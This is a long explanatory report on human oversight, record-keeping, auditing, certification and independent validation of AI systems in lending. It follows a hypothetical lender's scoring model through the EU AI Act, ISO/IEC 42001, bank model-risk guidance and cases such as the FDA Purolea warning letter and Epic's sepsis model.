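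The study covered 19 doctors and compared only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the roughly three months before the AI software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the roughly three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study by Budzyń and colleagues does not establish that AI caused the fall, because it used existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 rather than 62), and more of them were men. The fall persisted after adjustment for age and sex, but adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. The study also had no comparison with centres that had never introduced AI, so other changes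 that winter could have contributed.

Other measures in the same study changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. If doctors were losing skill, they may have been missing mainly the less dangerous growths.

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The science news service Scimex points out that the result may not apply to less experienced doctors. It also quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who took no part in the study, describing it as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have come to rely on the software to direct their attention, and searched less carefully on days without it. The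 study can't show which explanation is right, but reliance on the software would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Patients may still be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. The loss matters when the software is off and people have to take over. The lender could guard against it by having officers decide some files without a score every month and tracking their accuracy.

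### Do oversight rules protect the organisation?

In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, which Wilson and colleagues quote, Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. The rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds no empirical support for this. He says the rules also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms", because they let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person is in charge, and avoid responsibility when it causes harm.

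Suppose a regulator objects that our lender's model wrongly refuses 12 per cent of newly self-employed applicants. The lender replies that the model only makes recommendations and that a trained officer signs every refusal. If the officers rarely catch these errors, their signatures have helped the lender keep a model it would otherwise have had to repair. Wilson and colleagues call this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are.

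The experiments only partly support the first step. As Green would expect, staff in the Joint Research Centre's study did not filter out a bias that the researchers had warned them about. But the knee clinicians corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors. It seems that some people can oversee some systems, but nobody should assume this without a test. None of these experiments tested the second step, which is a claim about how organisations behave. It is plausible wherever legal requirements are looser for decisions that a person reviews, as they are in California.

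The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame, even if that person had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. At the lender, the record of a wrong refusal would show the name of the officer who approved it, but not that of the manager who had left three officers to review 480 files a day. The EDPS likewise warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

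The knee study makes such blame look especially unfair. If clinicians cannot tell when an AI system has misled them, disciplining them afterwards is unlikely to make them better at noticing.

One reply is that oversight has purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as part of fairness, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that human oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability but is no panacea. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want a human reviewer to explain the decision, listen to an objection and take responsibility for the answer, even if the reviewer makes as many mistakes as the model.

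This is a good argument for appeals. An applicant who appeals can bring new information, such as a corrected payslip, and the officer can take the time to consider it. It is a weaker argument for having an officer approve every decision, because the applicant never gets to speak to that officer. Teodorescu and colleagues also observe that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a human is involved. If the human changes nothing, that trust is misplaced, which is Green's complaint.

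### Requiring proof before deployment

Others accept that human oversight often fails and would require organisations to show that theirs works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, recommended using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harmful outcomes in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for making tests of oversight compulsory. It cited child welfare staff in the UK who corrected erroneous advice from an algorithm, but also reported that participants in the writers' own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

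Green proposes a similar solution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works and obtain public approval. He therefore objects less to human oversight itself than to relying on oversight that nobody has tested.

Few deployers could afford a trial as large and long as Sweden's MASAI, which needed about 100,000 women and at least two years of follow-up to detect small differences in a rare outcome between two separate groups. A lender can ask a simpler question, because it can compare the model's decision with the officer's on the same file.

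Before launch, officers could review a batch of past applications with the model's recommendations. Review changes the outcome only where an officer disagrees with the model, so the lender needs to examine only those files. Experienced underwriters could decide them without seeing the score or the officer's decision. If the only options are approval and refusal, and all errors count equally, review reduces errors when more than half of the officers' changes are right.

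In the earlier worked example, officers changed 610 recommendations in a month, and only 120 of the changes were right. If the underwriters examined a random sample of 50 changes, they would expect to find about 10 correct ones, far too few to be due to chance. After a few days' work, the lender would know that its officers were adding errors. It could then give them better information, send them fewer files or have a second officer confirm each change, then repeat the test.

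This test shows whether review helps overall, but the lender would still need to plant files with known errors to find out how many of the model's errors the officers miss. The lender should also break the results down by group, because officers whose changes are mostly right could still be overriding the model in favour of the applicants they prefer, as the professionals in Italy and Germany did.

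## Records, internal audit and certification in an AI management system

Officers who did well in a test before launch can still confirm a wrong refusal months later. Suppose our lender refuses an applicant in March. The scoring model puts the applicant below the cut-off, an officer agrees, and the language model drafts a letter citing insufficient income. In November the applicant complains that they earn far more than the lender requires. The lender can find out what went wrong only if it kept the right records in March.

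### What it takes to reconstruct one refusal

The obvious records to keep are the application, the score, the cut-off and the letter. Because a language model and an officer were also involved, the lender also needs to record what information was available to each.

| Record from March | What the lender can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The application data exactly as the scoring model received them | Whether a clerk entered a monthly salary as an annual one |
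| The version of the scoring model, the score and the cut-off | Whether the same data still produce the same score |
| The version of the language model, its settings and the full prompt | Whether the lender's own instructions led to a wrong reason |
| Any documents the system retrieved, such as the lending policy | Whether the model worked from an outdated policy |
| The model's draft and the letter as posted | Whether the model or the officer introduced the error |
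| What the officer's screen showed, what they opened, when they decided and what they changed | Whether the officer had a fair chance of noticing the error |
| The approval that put these versions into use, with test results and conditions | Whether somebody had knowingly accepted this weakness |

A prompt is the text that a system gives a language model, in this case the lender's instructions and the applicant's details. Many systems also look up documents and add them to the prompt. If the lender lowered its minimum income in February but the system retrieved last year's policy, the model could give a false reason even though it followed its instructions. An investigator who had only the letter would probably blame the model.

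The lender can record what its officers saw by keeping a copy of each version of the screen and logging which version an officer used and which documents they opened. If the payslip failed to load, the lender has a technical fault to fix, and disciplining the officer wouldn't help.

The approval is easy to overlook because another department usually writes it months before the refusal. Suppose the head of risk approved the scoring model on condition that officers decide every newly self-employed applicant's case by hand. If the applicant was newly self-employed, the March refusal broke that condition, and the lender can't call it an unforeseen fault. Similarly, IAPP says that good evidence of oversight consists of a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

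All these records need a shared reference number. The lender decides about one application a minute. If the language model's log records only the time, and its clock is two minutes slow, an investigator could match the complaint to another applicant's letter.

### What the AI Act requires developers and deployers to keep

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems, such as the scoring model, from 2 December 2027. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the articles on logs and retention periods. The table follows the amended text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

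| Article | Who | What | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 17 | Developer | Run a documented quality management system | No period of its own; Article 18 covers the documents |
| 18 | Developer | Keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the EU declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessors | Until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
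| 19 | Developer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |

The two retention periods differ greatly. If the lender launched its scoring model in January 2028, an inspector in 2035 could still read how the lender had designed and tested it, but might not be able to examine any decision from its first year. The lender could have deleted the March logs of the disputed refusal in September, two months before the complaint.

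Six months is only a minimum, and a lender would struggle to argue that it suits a system whose mistakes come to light through complaints. Earnest, the student loan company in the Massachusetts settlement, must keep its documentation of algorithmic decisions for four years. According to the European Commission, deployers that are financial institutions subject to EU governance rules for the sector must keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, so that law probably determines when our lender may delete them.

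Article 12 is vague about what a log must contain. It requires the logging of events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after launch and check how it operates. Only remote biometric identification has a list of minimum contents, which covers when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A credit-scoring log that recorded inputs and scores but nothing about the officers might well comply, although the lender could use it to reconstruct only the scoring model's part in a decision.

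The words "under their control" matter when another company hosts the system. If our lender bought its scoring model as an online service, the developer might hold all the logs, and the lender would have no duty to keep any. If the system includes a way for deployers to collect, store and interpret logs, the developer's instructions must describe it. A lender should read those instructions before it signs the contract, because it will have to answer the complaint.

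Under Article 17, a developer's quality management system must cover 13 subjects, including data management, record-keeping, a framework that sets out which managers and staff are responsible for what, and procedures for testing and validation before, during and after development. The effort may be proportionate to the developer's size. Financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following their sector's governance rules, but they must still separately meet its requirements on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

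Authorities can demand the documentation, and also the logs if the developer controls them. Under the amended Act, national bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation through the authority that supervises AI systems. This could matter for a pattern like the one alleged at Earnest.

These duties probably don't cover the language model that drafted the letter. The applicant's complaint is partly about that letter, so the lender would be unwise to keep only the records the Act requires.

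### Why the records may still not settle the dispute

A scoring model normally returns the same score for the same data. If the lender runs the March application through the March version and gets a different score, one of its records must be wrong or incomplete. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the lender can't rely on running the same prompt again in November to recover the March letter.

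It takes many reruns to show how often the model makes a given mistake. Suppose the model gives a wrong reason for this applicant 2 per cent of the time. The chance that 50 reruns all give the right reason is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so 50 correct letters would not rule out the mistake. The lender would need about 150 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

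Even that is possible only if the March version still exists. The technology company may have updated the model since, perhaps without changing its name. The lender can ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed, dated version, notice before any change, and access to old versions for as long as applicants can complain. If the company refuses, the lender could run the same 200 old refusals through the model every week and save the letters. A sudden change in the results would at least show roughly when the model changed.

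The AI Act helps more if the supplied model is part of a high-risk system. Article 25 requires the system's developer and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the developer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The 2026 amendment added breaches of this duty to the list of offences that can lead to a fine. Article 25 doesn't mention notice of changes, so a developer would still have to negotiate for it.

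When a customer turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must provide documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not make that change. A cautious developer will presumably include this prohibition in its standard terms, and a lender that ignored it would have to prove compliance without the developer's help.

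Under the GDPR, however, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its purpose, and the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The lender has a good reason to keep a refused applicant's file while a complaint is possible. After that, it could remove names and account numbers and keep the rest for validation, although a file with someone's employer, postcode and exact income may still identify them.

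The conflict is sharpest for tests of discrimination. The amended Act lets developers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. They must record why they needed the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later auditor could therefore read why the lender used ethnicity data to test for bias and what it found, but could not repeat the test on the same data.

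Someone may also have edited the log. The lender's engineers can usually change it, and the lender has an interest in the outcome of the complaint. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it unnoticed. As a simple precaution, the lender can compute a short code, called a digest, from each day's log and send it to someone outside the company. Any later change to the log would produce a different digest. This doesn't detect entries that an engineer changed before computing the digest, or events that the system never logged.

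### ISO/IEC 42001 as a cycle

Records are only useful if somebody reads them and acts on what they find. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for AI management systems, an organisation does this routinely, in a repeating cycle of planning its controls, running them, checking them and correcting what doesn't work.

Our lender would first decide which of its AI systems the management system covers. In a risk assessment, it would work out what could go wrong and how likely and serious that is. In a separate impact assessment, it would consider the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The distinction matters in lending because a wrong refusal that loses the lender one customer's profit may mean the applicant loses a home.

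The lender then chooses controls for the risks it wants to reduce. An annex to the standard lists controls to consider on subjects such as data quality, testing, event logs, suppliers and information for users. To reduce the risk that the model scores an applicant wrongly, the lender might choose officer review, with a written rule that the officer must compare the income in the application with the payslip before confirming a refusal.

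While the controls are running, the lender monitors whether they work. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether staff follow it. According to Bright Defense's *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?*, a vendor's guide, internal auditors typically look at policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, a selection of controls, earlier findings, and records showing that processes run as documented. Auditors can be employees or hired professionals, provided they are objective and impartial.

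In the management review, senior managers consider the audit results and decide what to change. The corrections then feed into the next risk assessment.

An auditor needs criteria, and the organisation itself sets many of them. If the lender's procedure only requires an officer to "review" each refusal, an officer who glances at the score and clicks has arguably complied. The payslip rule gives the auditor a specific requirement to test.

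### One finding, from discovery to closure

Suppose the internal auditor exports the log of last month's 10,000 decisions and sorts it by how long each review took. In 800 cases, an officer confirmed a refusal within ten seconds of opening the file, and in 780 of those the officer never opened the payslip.

The auditor should not report the ten-second decisions straight away, because the recorded times can be misleading. Officers may open several files at once, read the payslips in another program and then click through the decisions in a batch. An officer who leaves a file open over lunch will also seem to have studied it for an hour. The auditor therefore sits with the officers for a morning and asks each to explain a few of their ten-second decisions. If the officers confirm that they skip the payslip on busy days, the auditor reports a nonconformity, setting out the rule, the evidence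 and the gap between them.

The officers' manager first has an experienced underwriter decide the 800 applications again without seeing the score. At 12 minutes each, this takes 160 hours, or 20 working days. If 60 of the refusals turn out to be wrong, the lender writes to those applicants and offers to reconsider.

That repairs the damage but doesn't remove the cause, which is the officers' workload. They have only about three minutes per file, and the payslip is often deep in a scanned document, so an officer who follows the rule on every difficult file falls behind. Carelessness is the more obvious explanation, and a reminder or a training course the obvious remedy, but neither would give officers more time. The manager now looking for the cause may also be the person who set the workload.

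Some remedies would change the log without improving the review. If the lender disabled the "confirm" button for the first 60 seconds, the ten-second decisions would disappear from next month's figures, but officers would do other work while they waited. A better plan would send officers fewer files, chosen by risk, and show the payslip next to the income figure. That plan might cost money or mean that some refusals go out without review, which in the EU raises the question of whether those decisions are solely automated. Only senior managers can make that choice, so the finding goes to the management review.

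Before the change, the lender decides what would count as success. Time per file is a poor measure because officers can spend longer on a file without reading it. A better measure is how many planted errors they catch. If officers caught 20 of 50 planted errors before the change and 35 of 50 three months after it, the improvement probably wouldn't be due to chance. The lender should also check that false alarms haven't risen.

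Someone other than the officers' manager, normally the auditor who raised the finding, then closes it. The last step is to correct the risk assessment, which probably rated the danger of wrong refusals as low on the assumption that an officer reviewed every case. That assumption was untrue for at least a month.

An auditor who looked only at documents would have missed this, because the lender had a procedure, trained officers and a signature on every refusal. The finding came from comparing the procedure with a log of which documents officers opened. The lender happened to keep that log, but Article 12 may not require credit-scoring logs to include this information.

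### What carries over from NIST's framework

A lender that already follows the NIST framework can use NIST's crosswalk to estimate how much of the ISO standard it has covered. The crosswalk is a table that pairs each subcategory of the framework with clauses and controls in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Some pairs are close, but others differ enough to mislead a reader who treats them as equivalent.

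| NIST subcategory | Paired with, in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the pairing may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.4: monitoring in use | Monitoring and measurement; operation; event logs | Very little |
| MEASURE 1.3: assessors who did not build the system | Risk assessment; internal audit programme; impact assessment | A test of the model itself |
| MAP 3.5: human oversight | Responsible development; technical documentation; information for users | Whether reviewers catch errors |
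| MEASURE 2.11: fairness and bias | Impact on individuals, groups and society | The control on verification and validation |
| MEASURE 3.3: reporting problems and appeals | User documentation; external reporting; incident communication | A way to get a decision reversed |
| GOVERN 1.7: retiring a system | Operation and monitoring | Keeping old versions to answer complaints |

MEASURE 1.3 is the best example of the problem. An internal auditor in a management system has to be impartial, but mainly checks whether the lender follows its own procedures. The auditor could correctly report that the lender tests its scoring model every quarter, as planned, without learning that the data scientists who built the model also run the tests.

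NIST's crosswalk links human oversight to only three ISO controls, all on development processes and documents. A lender could satisfy all three with a well-written manual. However, the crosswalk gives only the controls' titles, and the guidance under a control can cover more than its title suggests. NIST also links a neighbouring subcategory, on roles in oversight, to staff competence and objectives for responsible use.

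The crosswalk also contains small errors. For example, control B.3.2 appears in one row as "AI roles and responsibilities" and in another as "Management review inputs", a title from a different part of the standard. The table is a useful index for collecting evidence for both documents, but an auditor should check the standard itself before accepting that one requirement covers another.

### Quality records that nobody checked

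Companies can now produce the paperwork for a management system very quickly by having a language model write the policies and procedures. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warning letter dated 2 April 2026, describes an October 2025 inspection of a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. The company told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, the documents that set out how to make each product.

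The FDA objected that the company had not checked that the documents were accurate and met the rules, which is itself a violation. It did not object to the use of AI for the documents. Inspectors also found that the company had sold drugs without process validation, meaning evidence that its manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. According to the FDA's letter to the owner, the company replied that it had not known about this requirement because its AI agent "never told you it was required".

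This was an omission, which is hard to catch by reading. Someone who checks an AI-written procedure line by line may find every sentence correct and never notice the missing chapter. The reviewer needs to list the requirements from the rules themselves and look for each one in the document. Our lender would face the same difficulty if it asked its language model to write the procedures for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

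Perfect documents would not have been enough either. The FDA found that the company's quality unit, the department responsible for approving its work, had not ensured that staff followed procedures or reviewed batch records before releasing drugs. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. A company this badly run might have had poor records whoever wrote them, so the case is weak evidence that AI-written procedures are worse than human ones. It does show that a regulator will hold the company responsible for AI-written procedures.

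The company has stopped production. If it resumes and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output. The FDA also recommended that it hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) describes this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. An attorney quoted by Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, said the letter did not mean the agency was against AI, which fits the letter's wording.

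In one of the more conventional violations, the company relied on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report laboratory results for an ingredient, without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. A lender that accepts a technology company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of testing the language model has even less justification, because that certificate doesn't report any test results for the model.

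### Who certifies the certifiers

In July 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025).

Many of the additions concern conflicts of interest. In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2025) bars certifiers from advising their clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". Without these rules, a certifier could write the lender's procedures, audit them internally and then certify its own work. Certifiers may still teach generic public courses, and may point out opportunities for improvement during an audit if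 they don't recommend specific solutions. For example, a certifier could tell our lender that its officers seem to have little time for each file, but could not recommend particular software to buy.

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, repeats the bans on giving company-specific advice and on recommending particular AI systems or products, so that NABCB's assessors can look for each rule in a certifier's documents.

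The draft also allowed a certifier to combine several people's knowledge, because one person may not know enough about AI, the law and the client's business. To audit our lender, the team would need to understand both credit scoring and language models. Certifiers must have insurance or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to the draft, this covers damage from a certifier's failure to notice that a client breaks ISO/IEC 42001. It is not product liability, so it does not cover, for instance, the losses of applicants whom an inaccurate model refused.

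The length of the audit depends partly on how many people at the client work on AI. This makes sense for an audit of procedures, since more staff means more people to interview. Headcount is less suitable for judging harm to applicants, because ten people can run a scoring model that is used to decide 10,000 applications a month or a million.

Under the general standard, a certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one surveillance audit in most years and a fuller audit before renewal. ISO/IEC (2025) also provides for special audits and for suspending a certificate, withdrawing it or reducing its scope.

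### Why the certificate does not describe the model

A certifier assesses the management system. A company that wants a mark of conformity on an AI product, process or service must go through a separate kind of scheme, according to the introduction to the published standard (ISO/IEC, 2025). The management certificate can count towards that scheme, to avoid duplicate checks, but cannot replace it.

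A lender could cap wrong refusals at 3 per cent overall, measure the rate every quarter, report it to managers and file the minutes, and a certifier could find all of this in order. As with the NIST framework, the overall limit could hide the high rate among the newly self-employed. A good auditor might ask why the risk assessment doesn't mention groups with little data, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for the auditor to apply.

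The certificate still has some value, because an outsider has checked that the lender assesses risks, keeps records, runs internal audits and follows up on findings. A lender that does these things is much more likely to discover the problem than one that doesn't, and its next internal audit might find it. But the certifier sees only a sample of the work on a few days, and much of the evidence comes from the lender. If the internal auditor had never sorted the log by time, the certifier might not have done so either.

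The accreditation body checks the certifier, the certifier checks the lender's procedures, and the lender is supposed to check the model. Only the lender's check involves running the model on applications. Adding more checks on the lender or the certifier, however strict, would not make up for a weak test of the model.

When the technology company shows the lender a certificate, the lender should read its scope, because the certificate may cover one office or product line but not the service that writes the letters. It should also check that the certificate is current and that an accreditation body recognises the certifier. To learn how often the language model gives a false reason for a refusal, the lender will have to ask for test results on refusal letters or produce its own.

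## Independent validation inside an organisation: the example of bank models

A lender that wants its own test results can use a method from banks, whose US supervisors have published guidance on validating models since at least 2000. The best-known guidance is *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter usually called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. A shorter text, SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026, but SR 11-7 explains the reasoning more fully.

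### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, according to the letter's attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011).

A validator's incentives are what they gain or lose by finding a fault. At our lender, a validator whose bonus depends on the scoring model launching in March has a reason to approve it. The regulators recommended separating validators from developers, but they also mentioned pay and corporate culture, since separation does little good if everyone still earns more when the model launches on time. Competence means having enough technical skill to examine the model in detail. A lawyer with no stake in the launch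 could confirm that the documents exist, but probably not that the developers handled missing incomes correctly.

Influence is the ability to get a fault fixed, and it comes from formal authority, stature and the support of senior managers. A challenge fails if a junior analyst correctly reports that the model misjudges the newly self-employed and the head of lending launches it anyway.

People who use a model also notice its faults, but they tend to report the faults that hurt them more than the ones that benefit them. A sales manager will object when the model rejects a good customer, but is less likely to object when it approves a bad one whose loan counts towards this month's target. The Federal Reserve and the OCC warned banks about this in 2011 and advised them to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

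SR 11-7 allowed developers to do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent person critically reviewed their work and ran additional checks. That is still stricter than NIST's MEASURE 1.3, which calls only for independent people to be involved.

### Validating the scoring model

Suppose the lender's validators, who report to the chief risk officer, receive the scoring model three months before launch. They start with the developers' documents, which under SR 11-7 should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works. They can check this with a demanding test, rebuilding the model from the documents alone. If the copy gives an applicant a score of 560 and the original gives 540, either the documents or the code must be wrong.

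Validators next check whether the design makes sense, which the regulators call conceptual soundness. If one input is the number of months in the current job, an electrician who worked for one employer for ten years and then set up alone two months ago would get the same value as someone two months into a first job. The validators can object to this before they run any tests. Validators doing a similar review at Earnest would have had to ask what one could infer about an applicant from the default rate at their college.

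The validators then check the data. The lender can learn about repayment only from people it approved, so its 60,000 past loans might include just 900 to the newly self-employed, probably the strongest applicants in that group. The validators also trace a random sample of records back to the original payslips to see how often a clerk entered a monthly salary as an annual one.

A model can do well on its training data by fitting their quirks, so the validators also test it on loans that weren't used to train it. A common measure is the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Suppose the scoring model gets 84 per cent on its training loans, 81 per cent on other loans from the same years and 72 per cent on loans from the following year. The small drop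 is normal, but the larger one suggests that borrowers or the economy changed. Because the model will be scoring next year's applicants, 72 per cent is a better guide to its future performance than the other two figures.

If the developers try 50 versions of the model on unseen loans and keep the best, the result will overstate how well the model performs, because those loans were used to choose it. The validators should therefore hold back a set of loans that the developers never use.

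After launch, the validators compare predictions with outcomes. If the model predicted that 4 per cent of 1,000 borrowers would default within a year, the validators should expect about 40 defaults, and chance would rarely produce more than about 52. If there are 62, the model underestimates the risk, unless something like a factory closure hit many of the borrowers at once. This test takes a year, because the prediction covers a year, and it leaves out refused applicants. The lender could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off and accept the losses, as well as having underwriters decide some refused applications afresh.

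### How much 300 clean cases can prove

Validators often have to judge a model from a sample with no errors in it. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

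p ≈ 3/n.

If an underwriter decides 300 representative applications afresh and agrees with the model every time, the lender can conclude that the model's error rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. With only 30 applications and no errors, the upper limit would be about 10 per cent. Lowering it to about 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 applications without an error. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

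The rule also assumes that the cases resemble the ones the model will face and that the underwriter's answers are right. The lender can use the cases only once. If the first run finds four errors and the developers correct them, a clean second run shows only that those four errors were fixed. The lender needs 300 new cases to learn how the corrected model performs on other cases.

Subgroups need their own samples. A random 300 applications would include about 15 from newly self-employed people, and 15 clean cases would support only the claim that the error rate for this group is below about 18 per cent (the shortcut gives 20, because it is less accurate for small samples). Even if the model wrongly refused 12 per cent of this group, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of finding no errors in those 15 files. To support a claim that the rate is below about 1 per cent, the validators would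 need 300 clean files from the newly self-employed alone, more than half of a month's intake.

### Approving, restricting or refusing a model

The validators can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. At our lender, they might sensibly recommend approving the model for personal loans but not mortgages, and having officers decide every newly self-employed applicant's case by hand. In 2011 the Federal Reserve listed restricting a model's use among the steps senior managers could take when validation exposes a limitation, along with adjusting the model's output or relying on another model.

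Conditions on a model's use only work if the lender's systems enforce them. If a report bars the model from scoring newly self-employed applicants, for example, the software needs a rule that sends their files to an officer.

The lender also has to decide who can overrule the validators. If the head of lending can do it alone, the validators have little real power to refuse a model. It would be better to send disputes to a risk committee that records its reasons. An outsider might ask how many models the team has refused or restricted, but the answer can be hard to interpret. If the team has never refused one, it may be weak, or developers may have learned to fix obvious faults before submitting their models.

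### What an outside test revealed about Epic's sepsis model

The best-known test of a model by someone other than its developer comes from medicine. Epic, a US company that sells hospital records software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019.

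Epic had reported an AUC of 76 to 83 per cent, but the Michigan researchers found 63 per cent. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics, but the model identified only 183 of them.

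Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The lack of tuning could explain a badly chosen threshold, but moving the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms and leaves the AUC unchanged. The study covered a single health system and one historical version of the model, so other hospitals may have had better results, but they could find out only by running the same kind of test.

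The researchers could test the model without Epic's code, using the scores, the patients' records and a definition of sepsis they had chosen themselves. A bank that buys a scoring model can test it in a similar way with its own loans, and SR 11-7 applied equally to purchased models and those a bank built itself.

### What SR 26-2 changed

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
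| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | The same, but only if it is complex; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method, changes and data |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No mention | Excluded |

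The $30 billion figure is a guide rather than a strict limit, so a smaller bank may still fall within the guidance if it relies heavily on complex models. If our lender is a bank above the threshold, the guidance covers only its scoring model.

Effort now depends more explicitly on materiality, which combines a model's exposure (for example, the size of the loan portfolio it affects) with its purpose. A bank may need only to list an immaterial model, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. The scoring model would count as material because it affects the whole loan book, but its weakness with the newly self-employed might not attract much attention. If each of the 60 wrong refusals a month costs the bank $500 in lost profit, the total is $30,000. That is trivial for a bank of this size, but the refusals are not trivial for the 60 applicants. The 2026 guidance does not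 specifically mention comparing groups of applicants. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

The Federal Reserve still calls for effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and the standing to get a model changed. But it now states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is right, since a separate team can approve everything it sees. However, rigour is harder for a supervisor to check than an organisation chart, because judging it means reading the tests. Banks may also use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, with more attention to its limitations and perhaps limits on its use.

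The guidance is not binding, but a bank that skips validation and then loses money through a faulty model could still face action for unsafe practices.

Excluding generative AI may have changed little for the refusal letters. SR 11-7 covered only methods with a quantitative output, so a system that writes letters was arguably never a "model". The exclusion matters more if the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads an application and estimates the chance of default. SR 11-7's 2011 definition would have covered that system, but the 2026 guidance doesn't, so a bank could leave the scope of the guidance by switching to a technology that is harder to validate.

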